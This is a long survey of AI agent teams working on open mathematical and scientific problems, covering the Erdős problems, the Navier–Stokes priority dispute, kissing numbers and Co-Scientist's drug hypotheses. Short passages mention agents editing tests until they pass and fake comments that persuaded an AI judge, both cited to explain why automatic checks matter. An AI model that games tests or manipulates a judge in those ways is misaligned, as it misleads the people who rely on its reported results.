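Testers who use an open problem don't have to keep an answer secret, because none is known. If a proof checker or scoring program accepts the solution, they also know that it is correct. They still have to establish that nobody had already solved the problem.

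Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that catalogues the hundreds of problems the mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved. Smithsonian magazine reports that GPT-5 located solutions to ten of them that were already in the literature. Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, had announced in October 2025 that the model had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems. Bloom explained that "open" on the website meant only "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it."

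Finding those papers was useful, since the person who maintained the list had missed them. But finding existing work is a different achievement from producing a new proof, and the website's label was not enough to distinguish the two.

Problem 281 shows that a model can also independently solve a problem that older work had already made easier. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 produced a proof that used ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. Someone then noticed that an old theorem by Rogers made the problem much easier. The theorem does not seem to be available online, and a search found only three papers that cite it. It was therefore probably absent from the model's training data, but the problem was closer to solved than it had appeared. The model's argument may still be new, because it took a different approach.

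A new method can be stronger evidence than a new answer. A model could not have copied a method that nobody had applied to that kind of problem, although it could have adapted one from another field. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to an Erdős problem after a single prompt. The model seems to have used a method that was new for such problems. heise's *Creative solution* contrasts this solution with the earlier GPT-5 episode and quotes an assessment that previous researchers had concentrated on a less suitable approach.

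*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, is a more systematic test, with 68 problems that were open as of August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The researchers gave five systems up to $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68.

Fixing the list in advance prevents a company from announcing only its successes. Bloom also knows the problems unusually well, but he could still have missed a paper. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that it is new, so each solution still needs a literature search.

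### A rumour before a proof

In September 2026, a dispute arose over a result from OpenAI's agents that was new by almost any standard. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, always remain smooth. The agents proved that a fluid pushed by a smooth external force can, in finite time, develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down.

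Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had already been working on closely related questions. They used AI models to help prove a similar result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result 12 hours after Buckmaster announced the pair's work. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method.

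Their unpublished work could have reached OpenAI in several ways, including through training. Awan (2026) explains in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* that Buckmaster said he had put drafts into Codex, an OpenAI tool, and asked whether the company had trained its model on them. OpenAI later said that his prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, according to Smithsonian magazine. Outsiders cannot check this directly because the training data is secret, and Buckmaster did not claim to know that OpenAI had used his drafts.

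The agents also had a cached copy of the internet, which would not have contained the pair's private drafts but could have contained published work that both teams built on. Buckmaster attributes much of his success to earlier papers by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Two groups that start from the same papers may arrive at similar methods without copying each other.

People could also have passed on a hint. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI began its effort on September 1, after its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. Even without any mathematics, such a rumour is useful because it suggests that a problem is within reach of current methods. OpenAI first set its agents to work on all the remaining prize problems. Awan reports that the company focused fully on Navier–Stokes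 only after the agents produced a promising result on the Euler equations.

Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied that the pair's work had influenced the result. According to Scientific American, he said that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem by a completely different method, though its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs. The different Euler proof supports his account. But the model developed the Navier–Stokes proof after the date when, according to Buckmaster, news of the pair's work had reached OpenAI, so the timing does not rule out influence.

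A proof checker cannot resolve such a dispute, because a proof is equally valid whether its authors worked independently or followed a hint. The public evidence shows that the agents started with help from earlier human research and that a rumour about other people's success prompted the project, but it does not show that OpenAI copied the pair's work.

### Separating communication from the model

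Even if a solution is completely new, debate may not have contributed to it. GPT-5.4 Pro produced its Erdős solution from a single prompt. To measure what debate adds, researchers have to run the same model many times without debate.

The best available example is LP85, the ARC-AGI-3 game that no solo agent solved in 64 runs. This does not prove that a solo agent could never solve it. If its chance of success on each run is $p$, the chance of 64 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{64}$. The highest value of $p$ that leaves at least a 5% chance of this happening is

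$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/64} \approx 0.046.$$

This is the 95% upper bound on the solo success rate, about 4.6%. At that rate, five independent runs would include at least one success with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.046)^5 \approx 0.21.$$

Teams of five communicating agents succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, or 65%. If their true chance had been only 21%, they would have done this well about once in 40,000 experiments. LP85 was the most striking of 25 games, so some of the teams' lead there could be luck that the researchers noticed afterwards. Even allowing for 25 chances to find such a result, the probability is only about 1 in 1,600.

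Teams used nearly twice as many tokens per agent, so a fairer comparison for a team of five would be ten independent runs. The chance that any of the ten would succeed is at most 37%. Even at that upper bound, it would take 23 independent runs to reach 65%.

Training data alone cannot explain this difference, because the solo agents and the teams used the same model. But communication can help agents make better use of what they remember. One agent might recall half of a published solution and another might complete it, in which case the team would beat the solo agents without producing anything new. The agents on LP85 also had no assigned sides, so the result does not separate the effect of argument from that of other communication.

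### An experiment that could separate them

A better experiment would compare four ways of using the same model on the same problems.

| Arm | How the agents work |
|---|---|
| Solo | One agent uses the whole budget and keeps a log of its own findings |
| Voting | Five agents work separately, then vote |
| Communicating | Five agents share a log and have no assigned sides |
| Adversarial | Five agents share a log, and two of them must try to refute the leading solution |

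Comparing the voting and communicating arms would measure the value of sharing findings. The communicating and adversarial teams would differ only in assigned opposition, so comparing them would measure its value.

Each problem should have a short answer, such as "true", "false" or a number, and a proof or construction that a program can check. The five separate agents could then vote on the short answer and submit a proof from the winning side. Researchers should also record whether any of the five found a valid proof, since the only correct agent might be outvoted. This result, called best@5, is a harder baseline for the communicating team to beat than the vote.

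The problems need to be hard enough that a single agent usually fails, but not so hard that every arm of the experiment fails. FrontierMath Erdős would be too difficult for a model that solves only two of its 68 problems, because nearly all the comparisons would be ties. Adamczewski and Bloom picked those problems from 652 open ones partly for their difficulty, so the remainder may include more suitable problems. A pilot study could identify problems that a single agent occasionally solves. The main experiment would need fresh solo runs, because some of the pilot failures would have been bad luck.

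Suppose separate agents solve 10% of the problems and communicating agents solve 25%. With about 100 problems in each arm, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At $300 per problem, running all four arms once would cost $120,000. Detecting a smaller difference would require more problems.

To give every arm equal compute, the experiment would have to count the tokens that agents read as well as those they write. Every arm would also get the same number of attempts with the proof checker, because a team might otherwise win by receiving more feedback. The solo agent and the separate agents would pause to reread their own logs as often as the teams paused to read shared ones.

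All the agents would search the same frozen copy of the literature, and the software would record which pages they opened. Researchers would fix the list of problems before the first run and choose from it at random, so that they could not pick a problem because they had heard a rumour that someone had just solved it.

After the runs, specialists would search for prior work on every valid solution, because experts' memories alone are not enough. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rate whether hypotheses were unpublished to the best of their knowledge. The experts did not know which system had produced each hypothesis, which protected against favouritism, but they could still mistake a published hypothesis for a new one if they had not read the paper.

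In this experiment, an editor would first rewrite all the solutions in the same style. The specialists would then search the literature without knowing which arm produced each solution. They would sort the solutions into those already published, those that follow in a few steps from published results, and those that need a step nobody has found in print.

The editor would also mix in some obscure results known to be old, to measure how often the specialists miss prior work. Suppose the specialists find the source of 80% of these planted results, and 50 of the agents' 100 solutions are old. At that rate, they would identify 40 of the 50 old solutions and mistake the other 10 for new ones. Together with the 50 that are new, 60 solutions would appear new, and one in six of those would be old.

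The researchers could also repeat the experiment with a model whose training text is public and search that text for the solutions. Such a model would probably solve fewer problems, so the experiment would need easier ones.

Finally, the researchers would count the wrong solutions that teams in each arm proposed before the proof checker rejected them. If the adversarial teams solved no more problems than the communicating teams but proposed fewer wrong solutions, opposition would be helping agents recognise good answers but not find new ones.

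## Have groups of agents solved open problems whose answers can be checked?

By December 2026, AI had solved famous problems that experts had been unable to solve for decades. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) calls the leading systems superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems. The best-known case is the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved in November.

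Some of the systems behind such results are groups of agents that propose ideas, criticise each other's work and revise it. A verifier then accepts or rejects what they produce. It is fairly easy to confirm that the results are correct, but much harder to tell how much the criticism contributed to them.

### The Station

*The Station* (Chung and Du, 2025) describes a simulated research community with no central coordinator, so agents choose what to work on. They read each other's papers, form hypotheses, submit experiments and publish results inside the simulation. No agent has to defend an assigned answer, so the Station is a communicating team rather than a judged debate.

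In *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment*, Wesley (2026) set agents from different model families to work on 12 construction problems and two further case studies in an environment called the Station. The goal in a construction problem is to find an object with certain properties, such as a very small set or a very dense arrangement. The 12 problems came from a catalogue that Google DeepMind had used to test AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves programs to raise a score. From time to time, the agents got a "holiday" from their work, during which they received random prompts meant to encourage open-ended thought.

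The agents obtained new results on five problems, including Erdős's minimum-overlap problem. The task is to split the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two sets of equal size so that, when every number in the second set is subtracted from every number in the first, the most common difference occurs as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the split {1, 2} and {3, 4} gives the difference $-2$ twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} gives each difference only once, so the second split is better.

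Anyone can verify a good split by counting. The Station improved the lower bound, a limit that no split can beat. Proving such a bound takes an argument that covers every possible split. Another result was an infinite family of Kakeya sets over finite fields, which are sets that contain a line in every direction in a space with finitely many points. Testing cannot confirm an infinite family either, so the agents had to supply theorems as well as examples. According to Wesley, they also explained why their constructions work.

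Wesley released the proofs, the checking code and all the raw dialogues. Readers can trace an idea back to the message where it first appeared and see what objections other agents raised. They could learn that an agent changed course after an objection, but somebody would have to run the Station again without the objections to learn whether the agent would have reached the same result anyway.

### Spheres in eleven dimensions

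The Station's third result concerns the kissing number problem, which several groups of agents have worked on. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 for circles in a plane and 12 for spheres in ordinary space. Nobody knows the exact value in eleven dimensions, so mathematicians compete to raise the lower bound by finding arrangements with more spheres.

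Such an arrangement is easy to check. The spheres fit if the lines from the centre to every two points of contact are at least 60 degrees apart. With 604 spheres, a computer has to compare 182,106 pairs. Rounding the coordinates to a few decimal places might hide a tiny overlap, so researchers prefer exact ones.

AlphaEvolve had reached 593 in 2025. Mikhail Ganzhinov, who had set records in other dimensions by searching only for highly symmetrical arrangements, thought the bound was weak. In *Researcher cracks new 'kissing number' bounds*, an article from the Finnish research institute HIIT, he predicted that it could go "well beyond 600".

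Agents on EinsteinArena, a public platform that Together AI built for agents to share ideas and partial results, then raised the lower bound to 604. The result came from multiple agents and runs. The agents submitted a series of solutions, discussed them in public and borrowed from each other, and the verifier also needed improvement during the work. The Station's agents later found new exact arrangements of 604 spheres, which did not raise the bound.

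In *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used another team of agents, Qiushi Engine, to raise the lower bound in 19 other dimensions between 25 and 55. In 25 dimensions, for example, at least 197,580 spheres fit. The system did the search, analysis and computer checks, and reduced each result to a written argument and a finite certificate that others can verify.

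These teams beat the best published results, as did the teams that set the packing and digit-recognition records. But AlphaEvolve and Ganzhinov had also set records without a community of agents, so the kissing numbers alone are not enough to conclude that the agents needed to communicate.

### Google's teams and Knuth's cycles

Teamwork, a feature of Google's programming environment Antigravity, divides a long task among several agents. Google (2026) describes teams that collaborate, criticise and revise over hours or days. By the end of August, teams running Gemini 3.7 Flash had solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

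KIberblick's *Antigravity* (2026) describes agents that try solutions in parallel and an automatic check, which Google calls a falsifier, that tests which solutions work. The falsifier can be a set of software tests, a simulator, the proof checker Lean or a speed test on real hardware. When agents rewrite a large program, they may start on a module only after the modules it depends on compile, and the result must pass the original tests. These rules stop an agent from putting a placeholder where the difficult code should be or editing a test until it passes.

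Persuasion also doesn't work on a falsifier such as Lean. The fake comments that persuaded the AI judge in Google DeepMind's debate-training experiment would not change whether Lean accepts a proof.

One of the seven problems comes from the computer scientist Donald Knuth. It uses a grid with $m$ points along each of three directions, $m^3$ in all. From any point, one can step forward in any of the three directions, and a step off the edge leads back to the opposite side. The task is to divide all the steps into three round trips that each visit every point exactly once. A grid with $m = 3$ has 27 points and 81 steps, so each trip uses 27 steps.

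Most of the early progress came from a single model. AI Beat (2026) reports that Claude found a rule for odd $m$ after grouping the points $(i, j, k)$ by the remainder when $i + j + k$ is divided by $m$. Filip Stappers, who guided the session, tested the rule for every odd $m$ up to 101, and Knuth then proved that it works. Within days, other people had used OpenAI models to find a rule for even $m \ge 8$ and write a 14-page proof, and one of them had used several agents to find neater rules for both odd and even $m$.

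All this happened by early March. In August, Google's agents produced more than 40 pages of proofs, which Lean verified. Formal proofs are an advance over tests on particular grids and proofs that only people have read. But unless Google's version of the conjecture is more general, its agents proved something that others had largely solved five months earlier, and the agents could have known about that work.

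It is also unclear how much people contributed. Google's August post described the teams as autonomous, but in November, Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity’s /teamwork* described all of its newer work in mathematics, chemistry and software as a collaboration with human experts.

### Six papers without a mathematician

Google's Cogentic, a team of agents running on Gemini 4, needed less help. On November 25, Google Research uploaded six papers by the system, totaling 274 pages. Cogentic started from the statement of each problem and no mathematician took part, according to the repository's description as reported in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews.

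| Problem | Before | Cogentic's result |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring with random choices, proven speed | No improvement in the bound since 1992 | A bound of the same form as the best practical method's |
| Factoring without random choices, proven speed | Exponential time | Less than exponential time |
| Approximate equilibrium in two-player games, found quickly | Error above 1/3 | Error of 1/5 |
| Rebuilding a graph from copies that each lack one edge | Proved if edges outnumber points by a growing factor | Proved if they do so by a large enough fixed factor |

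The error in the third row is the most a player could gain by switching strategy, when all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. One of the other two papers improved a bound for the discrete logarithm over certain finite fields, a problem related to cryptography. The other made slight progress on the log-rank conjecture, which is about how much two parties must communicate to compute something together.

The first factoring paper shows how a result can exceed the experts in one respect and have no practical use. Engineers factor large numbers with the number field sieve, but nobody had proved that it is always as fast as it seems. Cogentic found a different algorithm and proved that it can factor a number $N$ in about

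$$\exp\!\left(c\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right)$$

steps. The sieve's estimated speed has the same form, with $c$ at about 1.92. In Cogentic's proof, $c$ is 105.

For a 2,048-bit number, a common size in cryptography, the sieve's formula gives about $10^{35}$ steps and Cogentic's gives about $10^{1900}$. Dividing by every whole number up to the square root, much like the first agent's plan for 8,633, would take about $10^{308}$ steps. The new algorithm is faster than simple division only for far larger numbers. It matters because its speed is proved without relying on unproven assumptions, and number theorists had wanted such a proof for decades.

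### An average of exactly two

A week later, Google DeepMind published a proof of a much better-known conjecture. It concerns number systems in which factorisation is not unique. Among ordinary whole numbers, the only way to break 6 into primes is $2 \times 3$. If one also allows numbers of the form $a + b\sqrt{-5}$, there is a second way:

$$6 = 2 \times 3 = (1 + \sqrt{-5})(1 - \sqrt{-5}),$$

and none of these four factors breaks down any further. Extending the fractions by a square root in this way gives a quadratic field, and the field is imaginary if the number under the root is negative. Each field has a class group, a finite collection of elements that measures how badly unique factorisation fails.

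The 5-torsion of a class group consists of the elements that give the identity when five copies are combined. The number of these elements is always a power of 5, and it is 1 when only the identity qualifies. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that the average size of the 5-torsion over all imaginary quadratic fields is exactly 2. If only sizes 1 and 5 occurred, a quarter of the fields would have 5-torsion of size 5.

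新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), another Chinese news report, describes experts' earlier results. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn found the average for 3-torsion in 1971. For 5-torsion, the best result was Kannan Soundararajan's proof in 2000 that the total over fields of size up to $X$ is at most about $X^{5/4}$. The number of such fields is proportional to $X$, so mathematicians could not rule out that the average grows without limit, as fast as $X^{1/4}$, which is 1,000 when $X$ is a trillion.

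Cogentic and Aletheia2, two teams of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, proved that it is 2. The main paper is 191 pages long. Cogentic also wrote its main theorem in Lean, which accepted the proof without any added assumptions.

A 70-page companion paper deals with 3-torsion. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*, reports that it bounds the second moment, the average of the square of the size. Davenport and Heilbronn's average of 2 could in principle come from a handful of fields with enormous 3-torsion while all the others had only the identity. Let $t$ be the number of elements other than the identity. Its average is 1, and a standard inequality gives

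$$\Pr(t > 0) \ge \frac{(\mathbb{E}[t])^2}{\mathbb{E}[t^2]}.$$

For instance, if the average of $t^2$ is at most 10, then at least a tenth of the fields have 3-torsion beyond the identity. A bound on the second moment thus leads to the paper's other conclusion, that the size of the class group is divisible by 3 for a positive proportion of quadratic fields.

When the agents started, mathematicians had recently made a lot of progress on related problems, which 新智元's account of a field stuck for 55 years leaves out. Ellenberg's survey for the Bourbaki seminar in Paris describes rapid advances over the previous five years, including Alexander Smith's solution of the corresponding problem for the prime 2. Scientific American's *Mathematicians make a breakthrough on Gauss’s riddle, unsolved for 200 years* covers a new framework by Aaron Landesman and Ishan Levy, who work in a parallel setting where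 polynomials replace whole numbers.

They also had a strong collaborator in Carlo Pagano of Concordia University, a visiting researcher at DeepMind and the only human mathematician on the project. Faisal reports that the agents generated the arguments. But Pagano and Peter Koymans had earlier proved Stevenhagen's conjecture, and their proof is one of the three main advances in Ellenberg's survey. Few people were better placed to choose a promising problem or notice which of the agents' ideas deserved more time.

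### One model or thousands of agents?

Other laboratories obtained results at least as striking that same autumn, and their accounts of how they did it vary a great deal.

| Result | What produced it |
|---|---|
| A singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations | 10,000 OpenAI agents under the direction of mathematicians |
| The Unique Games Conjecture, and many others | An unreleased OpenAI model |
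| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic, separately |
| The Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge with internal Claude models |
| The average size of 5-torsion | Two teams of Gemini 4 agents and Carlo Pagano |

The figure of 10,000 agents comes from Kakaes in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's newsletter on mathematics and AI. For the second row, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 188 papers that OpenAI had released by October 7, some with Lean proofs. The papers cover approximation, graph colouring, the speed of matrix multiplication and many other topics, and OpenAI credits them to a single unreleased model.

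3-SAT is the problem of choosing yes-or-no values that satisfy a list of conditions, each on at most three of the values. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of values. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic credits an internal Claude model with finding the core of a faster algorithm without human input.

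None of this shows whether the agents debated. A single model can run as one agent or as thousands, so a laboratory that names only the model has not said how many copies ran or whether they read each other's work. Using many agents is not evidence of debate either. If one agent working alone had a 1 in 5,000 chance of solving a problem, 10,000 agents that never communicated would still have an 86% chance of solving it at least once.

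At the other extreme, Meta AI Research's *Solving Open Research Problems Together* (2026) describes six research papers by mathematicians who used no special system, only the model Muse Spark through Meta's ordinary chat service. At least some of the criticism in those projects came from people, who could tell the model where an argument failed.

Announcements of successes also leave out how many problems remained unsolved. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) gives a fairer count for one collection. In May 2026, about 500 mathematicians and theoretical physicists met in five cities to write open problems for the FrontierMath benchmark, and they graded each problem's importance in advance. Three months later, AI alone had solved five of the 49 accepted problems, and people working with AI had solved another five. These ten included 6 of the 22 problems rated "moderately interesting", 1 of the 6 rated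 as major advances and 1 of the 3 rated as breakthroughs. AI therefore exceeded experts on some important problems, though most of the collection remained unsolved.

### Objections that changed a proof

The effect of criticism is better documented in a few projects. Marc Lackenby, a mathematician at Oxford, used DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician on a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a list of open problems in group theory that dates from 1965. The question was whether every finite group has a "just finite" presentation, a particular kind of description by generators and relations. According to a second article by AI Beat (2026), the system wrote a proof that every finite group does, and a separate reviewer agent found a gap in it. Lackenby realised he knew how to fill the gap, and the system then completed the proof.

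The reviewer's objection clearly mattered, because it showed Lackenby where to look, but he repaired the proof himself. The objection may not have needed to come from a separate reviewer. The agent that wrote the proof might have found the gap if asked to reread its work, and so might Lackenby.

In February, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced the first version of Aletheia, which has this kind of review built in. One part of the system writes a solution, another uses ordinary language to check it for mistakes, and a third revises it. The system can also report that it has failed, which saves mathematicians from reading worthless proofs. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) gives Aletheia's score as 95.1% on a difficult set of olympiad-style proofs graded by human experts, and describes a research paper that the system produced without human intervention.

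Formal checking can also change an argument. *Stafford's conjecture on cyclicity of torsion modules* (2026) concerns whether a single element can generate each algebraic structure of a certain kind built from differential operators. One controlling agent kept the authoritative version of the proof while other agents searched for arguments and counterexamples. Direct attempts to construct the right elements worked only in special cases. The breakthrough came from studying what would be left over if the construction failed and showing that nothing could be.

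Agents wrote up this argument in the style of an ordinary paper, then translated it into Lean. Lean could not check some steps as written, so the agents had to repair each one before they could continue. These steps may have had real gaps or just left out details that a human reader would fill in. After Lean accepted the whole proof, the researchers and agents rewrote the paper to match it.

A proof checker tests whether a proof is correct, not whether its argument could prove more. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an agent that solved the problem it was given but did not generalise its construction, explain it geometrically or notice that it applied to a second conjecture. Human experts had to extract the general method. The agent had already passed the check it was working towards, but a critic told to ask for generalisations might have helped.

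### Taking parts of a team away

Experiments on teams have come close to removing the critics without quite doing it.

*CORAL* (2026) compares a team with a single agent. Its agents decide for themselves what to retrieve, propose and test, and they share a lasting memory. On mathematical, algorithmic and engineering tasks, a single agent beat older methods that search by fixed rules. Four agents found solutions that one agent did not find even when given four times the computing. Like Park and colleagues' experiments, this is evidence that working in a group helps, but the agents shared both discoveries and criticism, so the gain can't be credited to either one alone.

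*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) added two features to the Station: a Supervisor, which is an agent that approves research plans and monitors progress, and a periodic self-review, in which agents reconsider whether their work is new and important. A later experiment removed both. In one task, the agents had to rediscover 11 published findings about how a game-playing program plans its moves. They recovered 75.8% of the findings with both features and 57.9% without them, a difference of about two findings.

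This is the closest thing to a test without critics, but it is still not a good match. The task had no proof or score for the agents to work towards, and an AI model graded their final reports. Du and Chung also removed the Supervisor and the self-review together, so the test can't separate their effects.

The Supervisor also hardly acted as an opponent. Each agent had to commit to its research plan for a fixed period, and the Supervisor allowed it to switch only in exceptional cases, such as when essential software was missing. Similarly, 71.7% of the self-reviews led to experiments that deepened or tested the agent's existing line of research. The agents may have done better because these rules kept them from giving up on difficult questions too soon, not because anyone refuted their ideas.

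## Do groups of agents produce new ideas where no automatic check exists?

A biologist who suspects that a drug will slow a disease cannot test the idea with a proof checker. Someone has to decide which of many ideas to test, then run an experiment that may take months. When groups of agents work on such questions, the agents themselves or people who read their proposals do much of the judging.

### How Co-Scientist develops and ranks hypotheses

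Google's Co-Scientist, which produced the hypothesis about phage tails, uses debate to develop ideas and to choose between them. The version Gottweis and colleagues tested runs on Gemini 2.0. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, and a supervising agent divides the work among agents with different instructions.

The Generation agent reads papers on the web and proposes hypotheses. One of its methods is a simulated debate, in which the model plays several experts who criticise an idea over several turns and finish with a refined version. The Reflection agent then acts as a peer reviewer. It discards ideas with obvious flaws, searches the literature to see whether the rest are correct and new, and can split a hypothesis into its assumptions and assess each one.

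Each surviving hypothesis enters a tournament with an Elo rating of 1,200, which rises or falls as the Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs. The agent simulates a debate between leading hypotheses before picking a winner, and gives lower-ranked ones a single quick comparison. The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or repairing the leading ones. The originals stay in the tournament, so a bad revision cannot replace them.

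A last agent, Meta-review, summarises the recurring criticisms, and the software adds this summary to the other agents' instructions. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of searching for drugs against ALS, a disease of the nervous system. If 90% of reviews mention that a certain drug cannot pass from the blood into the brain, the summary should prompt every later reviewer to check whether a drug can do so. The cycle then repeats, with the model's weights unchanged.

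### Ratings from the system's own judge

Gottweis and colleagues ran the system on 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine, and sorted the hypotheses for each goal into ten groups by when they appeared. The best rating and the average of the ten best ratings both rose from the earliest group to the latest, with no sign of levelling off.

For 15 of the goals, the biomedical experts who set them also wrote their best guess at a solution. Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually overtook these guesses in the tournament ratings. When the system revised the experts' guesses, the revised versions received even higher ratings. Two models working alone, o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, also did well in the tournament and used much less computing.

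All these ratings came from Gemini's own comparisons. If a new hypothesis is 200 points ahead of an old one, Gemini should pick it about 76% of the time, but that preference may have little to do with whether the hypothesis is true. If Gemini favors detailed proposals and each revision adds detail, the ratings will climb even if no idea becomes more likely to be right. An expert's two-sentence proposal would lose to every revision. The Meta-review agent's summaries could make this worse, because the other agents use them to see what has been winning.

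There is some evidence that the ratings track correctness. On GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, higher-rated answers were right more often, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. But those questions have known answers to choose from.

In a second test, closer to research, Gottweis and colleagues asked the system to rediscover a hypothesis from each of 200 recent biology preprints, with the answer filtered out of its search results. They then measured how often a review scored a correct idea above a wrong one, where chance would give 50%. Ordinary reviews did so 52.1% of the time, and reviews guided by the Meta-review agent did so 59.7% of the time. These figures describe the reviews and not the tournament, but they give little reason to trust a similar model's choice between two untested hypotheses.

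*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) found a similar weakness in a much larger study, in which 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas derived from their own recent papers. AI judges, including the best models available, agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings. Letting the judges search the literature or play the part of a scientist helped little, though a small model trained on the ratings did considerably better. The ratings are also an imperfect measure of novelty, because the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new.

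Gottweis and colleagues also asked experts to compare Co-Scientist with three other AI systems on 11 of the goals, without knowing which system wrote what. Co-Scientist got the highest scores for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). Its average rank was 2.36, where 1 was best and 4 worst. Random ranking would average 2.5, so the experts preferred it only slightly. They did not rank any human ideas, so the claim that Co-Scientist overtook the experts rests on the system's own ratings.

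### Which parts of Co-Scientist matter?

Among the components tested separately, web search had the clearest effect. Without it, the Reflection agent mistook published ideas for new ones, giving them an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10, compared with 2.38 with search.

The evidence for repeated revision is weaker. On GPQA, the best revised answer was right 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the best unrevised answer, but the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 11. On the biology preprints, revision raised an automatic quality score from 4.7 to 5.6 out of 10, but the plausible gain ranges from 0.05 to 1.7 points.

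Gottweis and colleagues tested debate on its own only as a way to pick the correct idea from a pair. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, a simulated debate was no more accurate than a simple comparison on 2,000 ordinary pairs. It was more accurate with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, and with both models when both ideas were highly rated. Debate also nearly removed the models' bias, stronger in the older one, towards whichever idea came second in the prompt.

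This is evidence that arguing both sides can improve a judge's decisions. It doesn't show whether the debates that generate hypotheses add anything, because Gottweis and colleagues did not report a run without them. They also did not report what Gemini would have found by using the same amount of computing to generate separate proposals.

### Drugs on leukaemia cells and liver tissue

Experiments on living cells can show that the system's judge is wrong. Gottweis and colleagues first used Co-Scientist to search 2,300 approved drugs for ones that might treat various cancers. Oncologists read its 30 leading candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer, and chose five to test in the laboratory. Three of them stopped leukaemia cells from growing. One of the three, binimetinib, was not a new idea, because doctors had already tried it in leukaemia patients with limited success.

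The researchers then asked the system for drugs that nobody had proposed for this leukaemia or tested on it in the laboratory. Experts picked three from its list, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. The table shows the concentration needed to halve the growth of each kind of cell, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| Leukaemia, KG-1a | 10 |
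| Leukaemia, NOMO-1 | 144 |
| Comparison cells without leukaemia, TK6 | 180 |
| Leukaemia, HL-60 | 870 |
| Leukaemia, MOLM-13 | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that KG-1a cells were 18 times as sensitive to KIRA6 as the comparison cells. But two of the four leukaemia lines were less sensitive than the comparison cells, so the drug would harm the comparison cells before it stopped those cancers. The idea was also only partly new. Co-Scientist's own review rated its novelty as moderate, because earlier work had considered treating this leukaemia by targeting the protein that KIRA6 blocks, though not with this drug.

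The researchers tested eight drugs alone, all selected by an expert from the system's lists, and four had little effect on MOLM-13 cells. They also tested seven drug combinations. Five worked better on MOLM-13 cells than the drugs' separate effects would predict, but only three clearly did on KG-1a cells.

Co-Scientist proposed drug targets for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, among the proteins that control which genes are active. Researchers tested drugs that act on three of these targets in small clumps of lab-grown human liver tissue. The drugs for two of the targets reduced scarring without harming the cells. One of those drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat a type of cancer.

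These are real findings, but the experiments lacked a comparison group. To learn whether Co-Scientist chose well, the researchers would have to test drugs that oncologists had picked without it, drugs from a single model's list, and a few chosen at random. Success on cells in a dish also doesn't show whether a drug will help patients.

People also did important parts of the work. In the leukaemia study, an expert spent less than an hour writing the goal for drug combinations and about three hours choosing candidates, and laboratory scientists did the experiments. Similar questions about credit arose in September 2026, when Anthropic announced that 950 Claude agents had made a discovery in molecular biology. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports the objection that such a system should not be called the discoverer, because new knowledge comes from collaboration and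 an ever-growing set of tools.

### A society of 936 agents

Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues gave agents far more freedom in *A Society of AI Scientists*, released in November 2026. In the twelve-week experiment, 936 agents in 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and exchanged 9,500 messages, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science. People ran the laboratories and chose the research topics, but according to Maier (2026) in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, they were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

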